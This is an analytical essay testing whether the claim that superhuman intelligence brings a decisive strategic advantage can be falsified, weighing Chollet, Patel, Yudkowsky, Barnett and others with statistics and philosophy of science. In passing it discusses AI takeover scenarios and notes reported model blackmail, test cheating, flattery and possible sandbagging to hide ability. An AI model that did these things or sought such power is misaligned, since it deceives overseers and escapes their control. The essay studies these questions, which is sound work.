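# Can the narrow-human-range reply to weak returns to intelligence be tested?

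## The objection, the reply and the complaint that the reply cannot be tested

A superintelligence would be a machine far better than the best human minds at nearly every kind of mental work. Some writers on the risks of AI hold that such a machine could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to prevail over all opposition combined. Whether they are right matters because people could recover from mistakes with a hostile machine only if the rest of the world could still outspend or outfight it.

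The weak-returns objection holds that superhuman intelligence would not be decisive, because very intelligent people gain little extra power. Throughout recorded history, people of differing ability have competed for power, and the cleverest mostly have not ruled. The usual answer, the narrow-range reply, is that humans differ so little in ability that their history cannot show what a much larger gap would do. Some critics find this answer too convenient. They doubt that the claim of a decisive advantage is still falsifiable once its defenders can give this reply. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation in advance, so that making the observation would count against it.

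### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library and then a researcher at Google, gave a well-known version of the objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet mainly argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at general problem-solving would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. As part of that case, Chollet argued that if intelligence determined outcomes, people with IQs far above the normal range would live unlike anyone else, solve the problems that had defeated everyone before them, and end up running the world. Chollet said they do none of this, and wrote that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power".

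Brendan Dixon summarizes the essay's examples in Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”*. Most people with IQs of 170 or more have led ordinary lives. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, reported 124, scores that many mediocre scientists share. According to Chollet, a low IQ does hold people back, but above about 130 further points make little difference. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Feynman was plainly very able at physics, so his score may only show that the test missed most of what made him good at it. The ordinary lives of people with very high scores are better evidence, though they too depend on the test measuring the right thing.

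Chollet also explained the pattern by arguing that people's body, upbringing and culture limit what they can do with their ability. As he put it, "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He would expect a superhuman brain in a human body in today's world to achieve about as much as a smart person does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), with a different account of where power comes from. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes, and skill with abstract concepts may be even more weakly linked to extreme power than height is. Presidents are powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard their governments as legitimate and do what those governments ask. Patel does think that intelligence is useful, but mostly to groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam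 engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the narrow-range reply in May 2008, nine years before Chollet wrote. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two diagrams. The first shows the scale of intelligence as people meet it in daily life, with "Village Idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other. The second shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line, with the two humans almost touching. The line continues far to the right with nobody marked on it. Yudkowsky reports that he showed the second diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at a conference in 2006, and that Hofstadter thought it was wrong and that Einstein belonged far to the right.

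Yudkowsky's reason for placing humans close together on the scale of intelligence comes from genetics, and *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, posted a month later, sets it out. Complex organs need many genes working together. Suppose a new mental faculty needed six genes, each useless without the other five, and each gene was present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Nearly everyone who carries one of the genes therefore gets nothing from it, so natural selection barely favors any of them. Complex machinery has to evolve one gene at a time, with each gene spreading to almost everyone before another that depends on it becomes useful. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation, which breaks up sets that have only partly spread.

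As a result, members of a sexually reproducing species share all of their complicated parts. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky suggests that Einstein may have had a dozen small, lucky advantages of the first kind, but could not have had an organ of thought that the village idiot lacked. Tooby and Cosmides had already used this reasoning in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990) to explain how there can be one human nature when every individual is genetically unique. Yudkowsky repeated it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using the example of ten parts that each occur in half the population and so occur together in about one person in a thousand. On this view, humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds.

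Two objections concern how much the genetic argument proves. A reader pointed out under the 2008 post that a gene can spread even if the gene it depends on is present in only a fifth of the population. Selection for it is then five times weaker, which may still be enough if the gene does no harm on its own. So "necessarily universal" is too strong, though "nearly always close to universal" would serve Yudkowsky just as well. The more damaging objection is that the argument establishes only that people share a design, not that they perform about equally well. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with small differences of trim and occasionally a part missing. But a car with two dead cylinders would lose every race to a working car of the same model. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* makes a related point against those who expect AI to pass through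 the human range very quickly. It argues that the similarity of human brains implies very little about how hard it is to build a machine at one human level and then raise it to another.

Yudkowsky's more recent answer puts less weight on genes. He and Nate Soares concede in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nerds do not run the world. They define intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's charisma as much as an engineer's skill. This answers the complaint that physicists are not presidents, but such a broad definition can make the claim harder to test. Patel's essay opens with a conversation in which someone points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means whatever wins power,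 then "more intelligence brings more power" is true by definition and cannot be tested against evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do not go that far, since what separates humans from mice is a fact about brains. But testing the claim still requires a measure of ability that does not include the power people have gained.

### The complaint

According to the narrow-range reply, all the effects that would show intelligence to be decisive occur above the human range of ability, where nobody can observe them. The claim that intelligence gives a decisive advantage is therefore consistent with anything people find in the human record, and no evidence they can now obtain could falsify it.

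Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about the same two authors. They ask for a theory with testable consequences for AI systems that precede superintelligence, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a superintelligence to examine. They call a theory with no such consequences "functionally unfalsifiable". But they mainly discuss what goals AI systems will have. Extending the complaint to claims about how much power greater ability brings needs a separate argument, because defenders of those claims at least have a statistical reason for setting the human evidence aside.

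### What a narrow range does to a correlation

The reason is range restriction, the weakening of an observed correlation when the sample covers only a small part of a variable's range. The CBU statistics Wiki gives an extreme case: take only people with an IQ of exactly 100, and the correlation between IQ and memory is zero, however closely the two go together in the population at large. For less extreme cases there is a formula:

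r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Here R is the correlation over the full range, r is the correlation in the restricted sample, and u is the standard deviation of ability in the sample divided by its standard deviation over the full range.

To derive this formula, we measure ability and success each in units of its full-range standard deviation. The line that best predicts success from ability then has slope R, and the scatter around the line has variance 1 − R². In a slice of the population where the standard deviation of ability is u, ability contributes R²u² to the variance of success, while the scatter still contributes 1 − R². The squared correlation within the slice is ability's share of the total variance, R²u² / (R²u² + 1 − R²), and taking the square root gives the formula.

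Suppose that ability and success correlate at R = 0.8 over the full range of minds, from mice to machines, and that humans cover a tenth of the spread, so u = 0.1. The numerator is then 0.08, and the denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.64 + 0.0064 = 0.3664, or about 0.605. This gives a correlation among humans of about 0.13. Ability therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in success over the full range but less than 2% among humans. Someone who knew only humans would conclude, much as Chollet did, that ability hardly matters.

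So a weak correlation among humans is compatible with a strong one across all minds. The difficulty appears when we estimate the full correlation from the human one. Statisticians routinely make this kind of correction, and R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard formula, which uses the observed correlation and the two spreads. If the observed correlation is 0.13 and humans cover half the spread of minds, the full correlation is only about 0.26. If they cover a tenth, it is 0.8, and if they cover a hundredth, it is above 0.99. A defender who is free to choose the ratio of the spreads can therefore get almost any correlation from 0.13 upwards out of the same human data, which is why the reply is said to be unfalsifiable.

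In ordinary uses, u can be calculated from recorded data. Jané's textbook *Artifact Corrections for Effect Sizes* (2024) gives the example of IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 in the US population. If the standard deviation among Harvard students were 10, u would be 10/15, or 0.67. Nobody has a comparable figure for minds in general, because there is no population of all minds from which to compute a standard deviation and no agreed scale on which to place a mouse, a person and a machine.

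The formula also holds only if the relation between ability and success is a straight line and the scatter around that line is the same at every level of ability. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that correlations are sensitive to both conditions and that selection can make the problem worse. Jané's textbook gives an example of how far off the corrections can be under mild restriction. Among people who took both of the main US college admission tests, scores on the mathematics part of the SAT correlate with scores on the ACT at 0.61. Among those who did well on the verbal part of the SAT, the correlation is 0.49, with u at 0.82. One standard correction raises it to 0.57, which is too low, and another raises it to 0.69, which is too high. In that example, the data still cover most of the range. With u at 0.1, most of the line lies outside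 the data, so the corrected figure depends nearly entirely on the assumption that the line stays straight.

The two sides disagree about this assumption of a straight line. Chollet claims that the line goes flat at a threshold IQ of about 130, and the formula cannot refute him because it assumes the line is straight. A straight line also creates a problem for the defenders, because range restriction weakens a correlation but, under the formula's own conditions, leaves the slope unchanged. In the worked example, one human standard deviation of extra ability still adds 0.08 units of success, and researchers could estimate that figure despite the noise if they sampled enough people. The human record is therefore informative if the line is straight. If the line instead bends somewhere above the human range, the record may well not show what happens there, but the formula no longer gives the strength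 of the full correlation.

### Three claims and a reply

The argument for a decisive advantage conflates three claims that can fail separately. Narrowness is the claim that the human range, the span of ability from the least to the most able humans, is small. Continuation is the claim that the return curve, which gives the success or power that each level of ability yields, keeps rising past the most able humans. Decisiveness is the claim that those further returns are enough to give a decisive strategic advantage.

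Success can stop rising with ability beyond the human range, as it does in noughts and crosses. Any adult who has learned the game can force a draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against a competent opponent. Whether politics or war has a similar ceiling depends on the activity itself, so facts about brains will not answer it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human cognition is nowhere near a hard limit, because the brain has limited cells, energy, memory and signalling speed. That is a good reason to expect ability to go higher, but a weaker reason to expect success to rise with it.

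Continuation can also hold without decisiveness, which is a claim about one party against all its opponents combined. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through normal market competition, and does not expect one AI to outthink the world. In that future, returns to ability are large and keep growing, but no single party can beat all the others together. Some of a party's opponents may be AI systems of nearly the same ability.

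The narrow-range reply establishes none of this, and strictly it is only a point about evidence. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet makes it with the example of John von Neumann, the mathematician whose colleagues thought him the quickest mind they had ever met. Yudkowsky writes that it is easy to imagine worlds in which a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster, gets a great deal done, while von Neumann himself is no more impressive than he was in ours. That is true, but it is about as easy to imagine worlds in which the giant brain soon runs into limits set by experiments, institutions and other people's consent, and von Neumann looks just the same. If the human record fits both kinds of world equally well, it supports neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says in the same piece that he is not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion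 there.

In practice, people move from the reply to the positive claim within a sentence. A commenter on *Against intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants for the sake of argument that power and intelligence are only loosely related among humans, but answers that this "wouldn't necessarily make it true for an out-of-distribution superintelligence". This is the narrow-range reply. The commenter then adds, "I think it very much wouldn't be", which is a prediction and needs its own evidence. As evidence, the commenter suggests that a superintelligence with an internet connection could find unknown flaws in software and break into whatever it liked. That may be right, but it doesn't depend on the human range being narrow. The complaint about falsifiability applies most strongly to someone who makes the prediction without offering such evidence and treats the absence of contrary evidence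 as support.

### Four questions for any proposed test

If the human record can't be used as evidence, other evidence is needed, and people on both sides have proposed sources. A contest provides stronger evidence the more closely it resembles the situation in the claim, and four questions cover most of the ways the two might differ.

A test needs an ability gap wider than the human range. A contest between a good player and a better one falls within the range to be disregarded under the narrow-range reply. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and passed every human player, clearly meets this condition, but only for Go.

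It also matters whether the domain is open-ended, meaning that nobody could list the available moves in advance. Patel suspects that games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people's intuitions, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning in isolation, while real power depends on authority and trust. If so, results from games would overstate the returns to intelligence. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think they understate them. Someone from 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. In an open-ended domain, the abler side can win with moves that the weaker side would not recognise as moves, which the rules of a board game prevent. A result from a closed game therefore does not carry over to an open-ended domain in any simple way.

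To test the claim of a decisive advantage, a contest must give the two sides resources as unequal as the claim supposes. In the usual story, the AI starts with some computing power and a network connection, while its opponents own the armies, the factories and the money. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ability as the power to win with less, and give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who can play most people without one of his rooks and still win. An even contest can show which side is better, but not whether that side could overcome the very large material handicap that the claim involves.

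The final question is whether both sides said beforehand what result would count against them. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining data only after the fact, but their critics could do the same. A critic can dismiss an AI's win in some contest by saying the domain was too artificial, and a defender can dismiss a loss by saying the gap in ability was too small. Either objection may be correct, but unless it was stated before the result came in, an onlooker can't tell whether it is a considered judgement or an excuse.

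These questions can be applied to a chess game that Yudkowsky cites against Chollet. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show that one brain can beat a thousand times as much brain matter, because humans combine their thinking so badly. That is a fair point about crowds, but the game is a poor test of decisive advantage because both sides were human, the game was chess, and Yudkowsky drew the lesson long after the result was known. The two sides' resources differed only in the number of brains, since both started with the same sixteen pieces.

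## The critics' case: the reply protects the claim from any evidence

No prominent critic seems to have published the charge that the narrow-range reply is unfalsifiable, so readers who want the strongest version have to assemble it from what critics have written about related claims. Critics usually aim the charge at AI risk as a whole, a version the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made well known. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument, which dismisses warnings that AI will destroy humanity as religious speculation because they have no testable hypotheses. The argument does not involve differences in human ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis comes closer in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than humans. Davis accepts that the gap between Einstein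 and the village idiot is tiny beside the gap between man and mouse, but asks why a large gain in intelligence should bring a large gain in power at all. He does not mention falsifiability.

### Nobody has measured the width of the human range

Solved for R, the correlation over the full range of minds, the formula for range restriction becomes:

R = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)u²)

Suppose ability and some measure of success correlate at r = 0.3 among humans. The correlation corrected for the narrow human range then depends on u, the human spread of ability as a fraction of the full spread.

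| u | Corrected correlation | Share of the variance in success that goes with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 91% |

Critics would call u a free parameter, a number that a theory depends on but that no measurement determines. With u free, the claim that ability is almost all-important across the full range of minds is compatible with any positive correlation among humans.

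The defender's claim is incompatible with a correlation that is exactly zero or negative, because the corrected correlation is then also zero or negative, whatever the value of u. But researchers would have great trouble observing such a correlation. If r is 0.02 and u is 0.01, the corrected correlation is 0.89, and it takes a sample of roughly 10,000 people to tell a correlation of 0.02 from zero.

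Several critics doubt that anyone could measure u. Davis writes that we have no useful measure, or even definition, of intelligence across animals. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified, although his argument includes an equation for how fast it grows. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the familiar diagrams that place species along a line, arguing that intelligence is not well defined across species and cannot be measured on a single scale. Even if everyone agreed on the measurements, u would depend on the choice of scale.

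MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* concedes that there is no such number but denies that the argument needs one. It quotes Bostrom's remark that even if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It also imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster. The merchant can't measure knowledge, and the word covers many different things, but the prediction is right and much better than assuming nothing will change.

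This is a reasonable answer to people who won't discuss intelligence without a precise scale, but it is weaker against the calculation above. The merchant predicted only a direction, and the claim that more ability brings more power can also be made without u. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage is predicting a size, enough power to beat everyone else combined, and needs u or something in its place. The better defence is to fix u beforehand from evidence unrelated to power, such as the effort it takes to move a machine from poor human performance to the best, and then accept whatever correlation results. A critic who treats the raw 0.3 as the final answer has also chosen a value, u = 1, and needs to justify it.

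### Popper, Lakatos and rescues after the fact

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. General relativity implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount, so finding no bending during the 1919 eclipse would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both by saying that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue.

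On its own, the claim that intelligence brings power seems to rule out a world in which the people in charge are only moderately clever. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that we live in roughly that world. They say that if skill at processing information were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. They cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, on which men who later ran firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, near the 80th percentile. Members of parliament averaged about 0.7. Doctors averaged 1.2 and earned a third as much as those chief executives.

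With the narrow-range reply, a defender can accept all of these figures without conceding anything. If the chief executives had averaged three standard deviations above the mean, defenders would surely have cited that as evidence that intelligence brings power. Both results fit the claim, just as both men's behavior fitted Adler's theory. By Popper's standard, the claim and the reply together rule out nothing, or almost nothing, about the human record.

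Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, thought this standard too strict when applied to one theory at one moment, because scientists often rescue theories from awkward facts, sometimes rightly. When Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, for an oddity in the motion of Mercury. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and general relativity eventually explained the oddity without it. The two rescues had the same form and differed only in their results. Lakatos therefore called a line of research progressive if its defensive moves lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if its supporters only ever accommodate facts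 already known.

The reply does fairly well on the first part of this test. Yudkowsky published it years before Chollet's essay, and the genetic argument behind it comes from work on human nature. It also has a consequence that nobody had in mind when they noticed that professors don't run countries. If humans sit close together on the scale of ability, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range at some skill should reach the top soon afterwards, which people can check without waiting for a superintelligence.

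However, the new prediction is about how narrow the human range is. An AI could race through that range as Yudkowsky's diagram suggests, and its success in the world could still level off just above the best humans. Le Verrier's rescue was different because the planet Galle found was what was pulling on Uranus. Critics want defenders to make a prediction about power, which the narrow-range reply alone does not provide.

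Davis looked to animals for evidence about power outside the human range. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power. Davis answers that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps, Davis suggests, a superintelligence will be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, which gets along fine even though the elephant's brain is vastly bigger.

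MIRI responds that machines could create much larger gaps than the one between elephants and mice. Light travels more than a million times faster than signals in the brain, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But this response repeats the narrow-range reply with mammals in place of humans. A critic drawing on Lakatos would point out that as soon as someone found an unfavourable comparison outside the human range, MIRI's response widened the range of minds that supposedly provide little evidence to include it.

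I don't think MIRI's answer is empty, because the figure of a million comes from physics and does not depend on the elephants. MIRI also says the advantage would shrink if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, since the time and resources needed to build one may matter more than the speed of thought. Researchers could study that now by recording how much of a typical project's time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for equipment, materials and results. A defender who committed to a figure in advance would be taking the kind of risk Popper asked for.

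### No predictions about the years before superintelligence

Barnett and colleagues call a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it predicts nothing before superintelligence, a criticism they aim mainly at an argument about AI motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very unlike human ones, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

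Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a list of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things too, so they are poor evidence of alien drives. They object even more to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say a model's friendliness is little evidence of what it wants, because companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour never counts against it, no observation of today's systems can be evidence against the theory.

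Under the narrow-range reply, the human record is similarly unable to count against high returns to intelligence. If brilliant people become powerful, that supports high returns, and if they don't, the range was too narrow to tell. But the complaint only partly applies here, because ability is easier to observe than motive. A model can pretend to be friendly, but winning a fair contest shows that it has the ability to win. The only way it can deceive observers about its ability is to underperform on purpose, which would make returns look lower than they are. So evidence about returns should arrive earlier and be clearer than evidence about motives, and defenders have less excuse for making no predictions about it.

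Barnett and colleagues also concede much of the claim about returns. They write that if people engineered human genes for intelligence over many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat all the unenhanced ones. In a podcast excerpted in *The concept of superintelligence just isn't that useful* (2025), Patel asked two of them what would happen to economic growth if the world gained a million John von Neumanns instead of a million ordinary people. Erdil agreed that the von Neumanns would have a much greater effect. These critics think more intelligence is useful both within the human range and beyond it, though a population of enhanced people differs from one machine facing everyone else.

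The critics reject the idea of a sudden jump in power. Barnett and colleagues place Microsoft between an agent with no power and one that could take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground. Similarly, Erdil said in the interview that a Go program keeps getting stronger as developers scale it up, and that human level is not a special point on the curve. If power grows the same way, there should be visible signs before a system gains a decisive advantage. It would first beat slightly better-equipped opponents, then much better-equipped ones. A defender could predict which contests AI systems should win and roughly when. On the sceptical side, Narayanan and Kapoor have already named two tasks at which they expect AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained humans, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest.

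One defender answered the demand for intermediate predictions in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. The commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a chain of logic is also evidence. Both points are correct. But a valid argument is only as certain as its premises, and the disputed premise, that success keeps rising steeply with ability above the human range, is a factual claim.

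Another common answer is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. This example also helps the critics, because physicists base that prediction on a half-life they measured by watching large numbers of similar atoms for minutes at a time.

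Probability theory also limits how much support anyone can draw from early results without taking a risk. A person's present confidence in a claim must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a defender is 50% confident that intelligence is decisive, thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI will win some contest against experts, and would move to 60% if it did. Then:

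0.5 = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × x

The solution is x = 0.1, so this defender must be ready to drop to 10% confidence if the AI loses. Someone who would have explained the loss away and stayed at 50% should not have become more confident after the win. Critics can reasonably ask anyone who cites an AI's victory as support how far their confidence would have dropped after a defeat, and whether they said so at the time.

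### The only full test is the event itself

Even if defenders make such predictions and they come true, this wouldn't prove the claim, because a machine can fully demonstrate a decisive strategic advantage only by prevailing over everyone else. Any smaller victory leaves open whether it could have beaten the whole world. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, accept something close to this about giving an AI the right goals. They say that people can test their theories only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the theories must then work on the first try once it is strong enough. A critic could add that years without a machine takeover don't count against the claim either, since a defender can always say that the machines weren't yet capable enough. The claim could then never be disconfirmed, and any confirmation would come too late to be useful.

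The best answer is that people often have good reason to believe in an event before it has ever happened, including events that begin abruptly at a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction is the clearest case. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and a single starting neutron leads to a total of:

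1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, and 100 at k = 0.99. When k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the reaction grows until something stops it. At k = 1.01, one neutron becomes about 21,000 after a thousand generations.

Someone who knows only the low end would add uranium until k had gone from 0 to 0.5, see the neutron count only double, and conclude that uranium has weak returns. Physicists who know the formula can use the same data to predict where the reaction will start to sustain itself. One divided by the total is 1 − k, which falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero at the threshold, so they can plot the line from safe measurements and see where it will hit zero. Enrico Fermi's team did essentially this in Chicago in 1942, taking neutron counts as they stacked layers of graphite and uranium. The pile sustained a reaction on December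 2, with 57 layers, close to where Fermi had calculated it would.

So a claim can be scientific even if its test comes late. But the physicists could estimate a quantity, k, below the threshold, and they had a formula, tested there, that connected their measurements to what would happen above it. It is unclear whether anyone has a comparable theory of intelligence, and the candidates so far are weak.

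Bostrom's equation is the obvious one to try. As *Don't Fear the Reaper* presents it, the rate at which a system's intelligence I grows is its optimization power O, the effort going into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance R, which is how strongly it resists improvement (this R has nothing to do with the correlation above):

dI/dt = O / R

If a system works on itself, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The prediction therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, and nobody has measured recalcitrance, O or I. MIRI fairly points out that Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only", but this means they can't be used to make predictions as Fermi used 1 / (1 − k). Even if every term were measured, the equation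 would give only the growth of intelligence, and a separate return curve would still be needed to relate intelligence to power.

Barak and Edelman have their own threshold theory, which leads to the opposite conclusion. They say that people who fear losing control of AI posit a second "phase transition", after the one that set humans apart from other animals. In the theory of computing, a system that passes a fairly low level of complexity becomes universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can compute anything that any other computer can. After that, it is limited by its total resources, and the sophistication of each part no longer matters. Barak and Edelman think humanity went through a similar transition and now combines its minds through language, printing and the internet, so they see no reason to expect another jump of the same kind.

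Universality is a solid mathematical result, but it concerns what a machine can compute eventually. Davis relies on the same idea to argue that a machine ten times slower can do anything the faster one can, given ten times as long. MIRI answers that saving time is exactly the ability Bostrom is worried about. In a war or a race to build a weapon, an opponent won't wait, so two universal machines can have very unequal chances. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a decisive advantage or provide a way to estimate one.

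The material handicap that a given lead in ability can overcome might be closer to Fermi's neutron count. Researchers could measure it while the stakes are low by giving the weaker side more time, money or people until the two sides win equally often. They could then see how this break-even handicap grows as the gap in ability widens. If it levelled off well short of the resources of the rest of the world, that would be evidence against a lead in ability being decisive, and it would be available long before any machine could attempt a takeover.

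## The defenders' case: the reply corrects a bad inference, and the claim can be tested in other ways

The critics treat the narrow-range reply as part of a theory of intelligence and ask what the theory predicts. Defenders can answer that the reply only removes a piece of evidence and isn't a theory. A barrister who shows that a witness stood too far away to recognise anyone doesn't need to explain who committed the crime, and the other side can check the barrister's claim by measuring the distance.

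### What von Neumann's career is evidence of

Yudkowsky used the reply this way in his answer to Chollet, which MIRI published in 2017. He wrote that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. He also wrote, "I don't see the strong Bayesian evidence here," about the attempt to infer limits on AI from the case of John von Neumann, who never ruled anything.

In Bayesian reasoning, an observation supports a hypothesis over its rival only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the rival is. The likelihood ratio, one of these probabilities divided by the other, measures how strong the support is. Let S be the hypothesis that returns to intelligence are strong beyond the human range, and W the hypothesis that they are weak there. The observation is that no genius has come to rule the world by intellect alone. If W is true, this is almost certain, with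 a probability of, say, 0.99. If S is true and humans are all close together in ability, it is still very likely, say 0.95, because even von Neumann was only slightly ahead of everyone else on the full scale. Someone who starts out 50% confident in S should then have a confidence of:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49

So the absence of a ruling genius from the whole of history lowers confidence in S by about one percentage point.

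These numbers are only illustrative, and a critic can dispute the 0.95. If humans differed widely in ability, strong returns should already be visible among them, and the chance of seeing no ruling genius under S might be only 0.3. The same person's credence in S would then drop to about 23%. The rebuttal therefore fails if the human range turns out to be wide, which people can investigate.

The many powerless geniuses in history are not independent pieces of evidence against S. If von Neumann failed to rule because the human range is narrow, Newton failed for the same reason. Similarly, someone who weighs a hundred letters on a bathroom scale and reads zero each time doesn't have a hundred independent pieces of evidence that letters weigh nothing. An objector who counted a hundred geniuses separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, would wrongly lower a 50% belief in S to below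 2%.

Defenders can also use this arithmetic to answer part of the complaint that they would have cited a world run by geniuses as support, yet concede almost nothing when geniuses don't run the world. The probability of seeing a ruling genius was 5% under S and 1% under W, so seeing one would have raised a 50% belief in S to 83%. But the overall chance of seeing one was only 3%, so not seeing one should lower that belief only slightly. Weighted by their probabilities, the large rise and the small fall balance exactly, as probability theory requires.

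Defenders sometimes use the human record as evidence of high returns to intelligence while denying that it can show low ones. In the same reply, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to Chollet's claim that people with extreme IQs don't solve problems previously thought unsolvable. Aaronson named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. That is a fair response about scientific discovery, but in the next paragraph Yudkowsky explains why the record can't show low returns. A defender could consistently hold that the record is informative about discovery but not about ruling. They would then have to explain why the same small differences in ability show up so clearly in physics.

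Critics can reasonably object that the same arithmetic stops the human record from supporting S. Someone who was 10% confident in S before looking at the record ends up at 9.6%, and someone who was 90% confident ends up at 89.6%. Their final confidence depends almost entirely on their prior, the confidence they started with.

### Whether the charge applies to both sides

Some defenders argue that the charge of unfalsifiability counts at least as much against the critics' view as against their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI progress, makes this argument most clearly, in the comments under MIRI's 2024 post on its communications strategy. Matthew Barnett had made his complaint about missing predictions there, and Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would say the same of him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next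 several years. After the two talked in person, Kokotajlo posted a summary of his position.

Kokotajlo calls falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation", meaning that "X is unfalsifiable" is shorthand for "X makes the same predictions as Y", where Y is whatever the speaker believes instead. If so, Y is just as unfalsifiable. A critic in that position should say that they find Y more likely on other grounds and don't expect anything to change their mind. Kokotajlo still thinks it's useful to ask whether people make risky predictions, because fortune-tellers and pundits avoid them on purpose. But he treats this as a question about whom to trust, and ranks MIRI above the average intellectual and below some others who work on AI risk.

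A commenter made the same argument under an earlier post, *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, using a picture of a dog in a burning room. Someone who predicts that the fire will grow is making a falsifiable prediction relative to people who expect it to die down, but not relative to people who also expect it to grow and think the dog will somehow survive.

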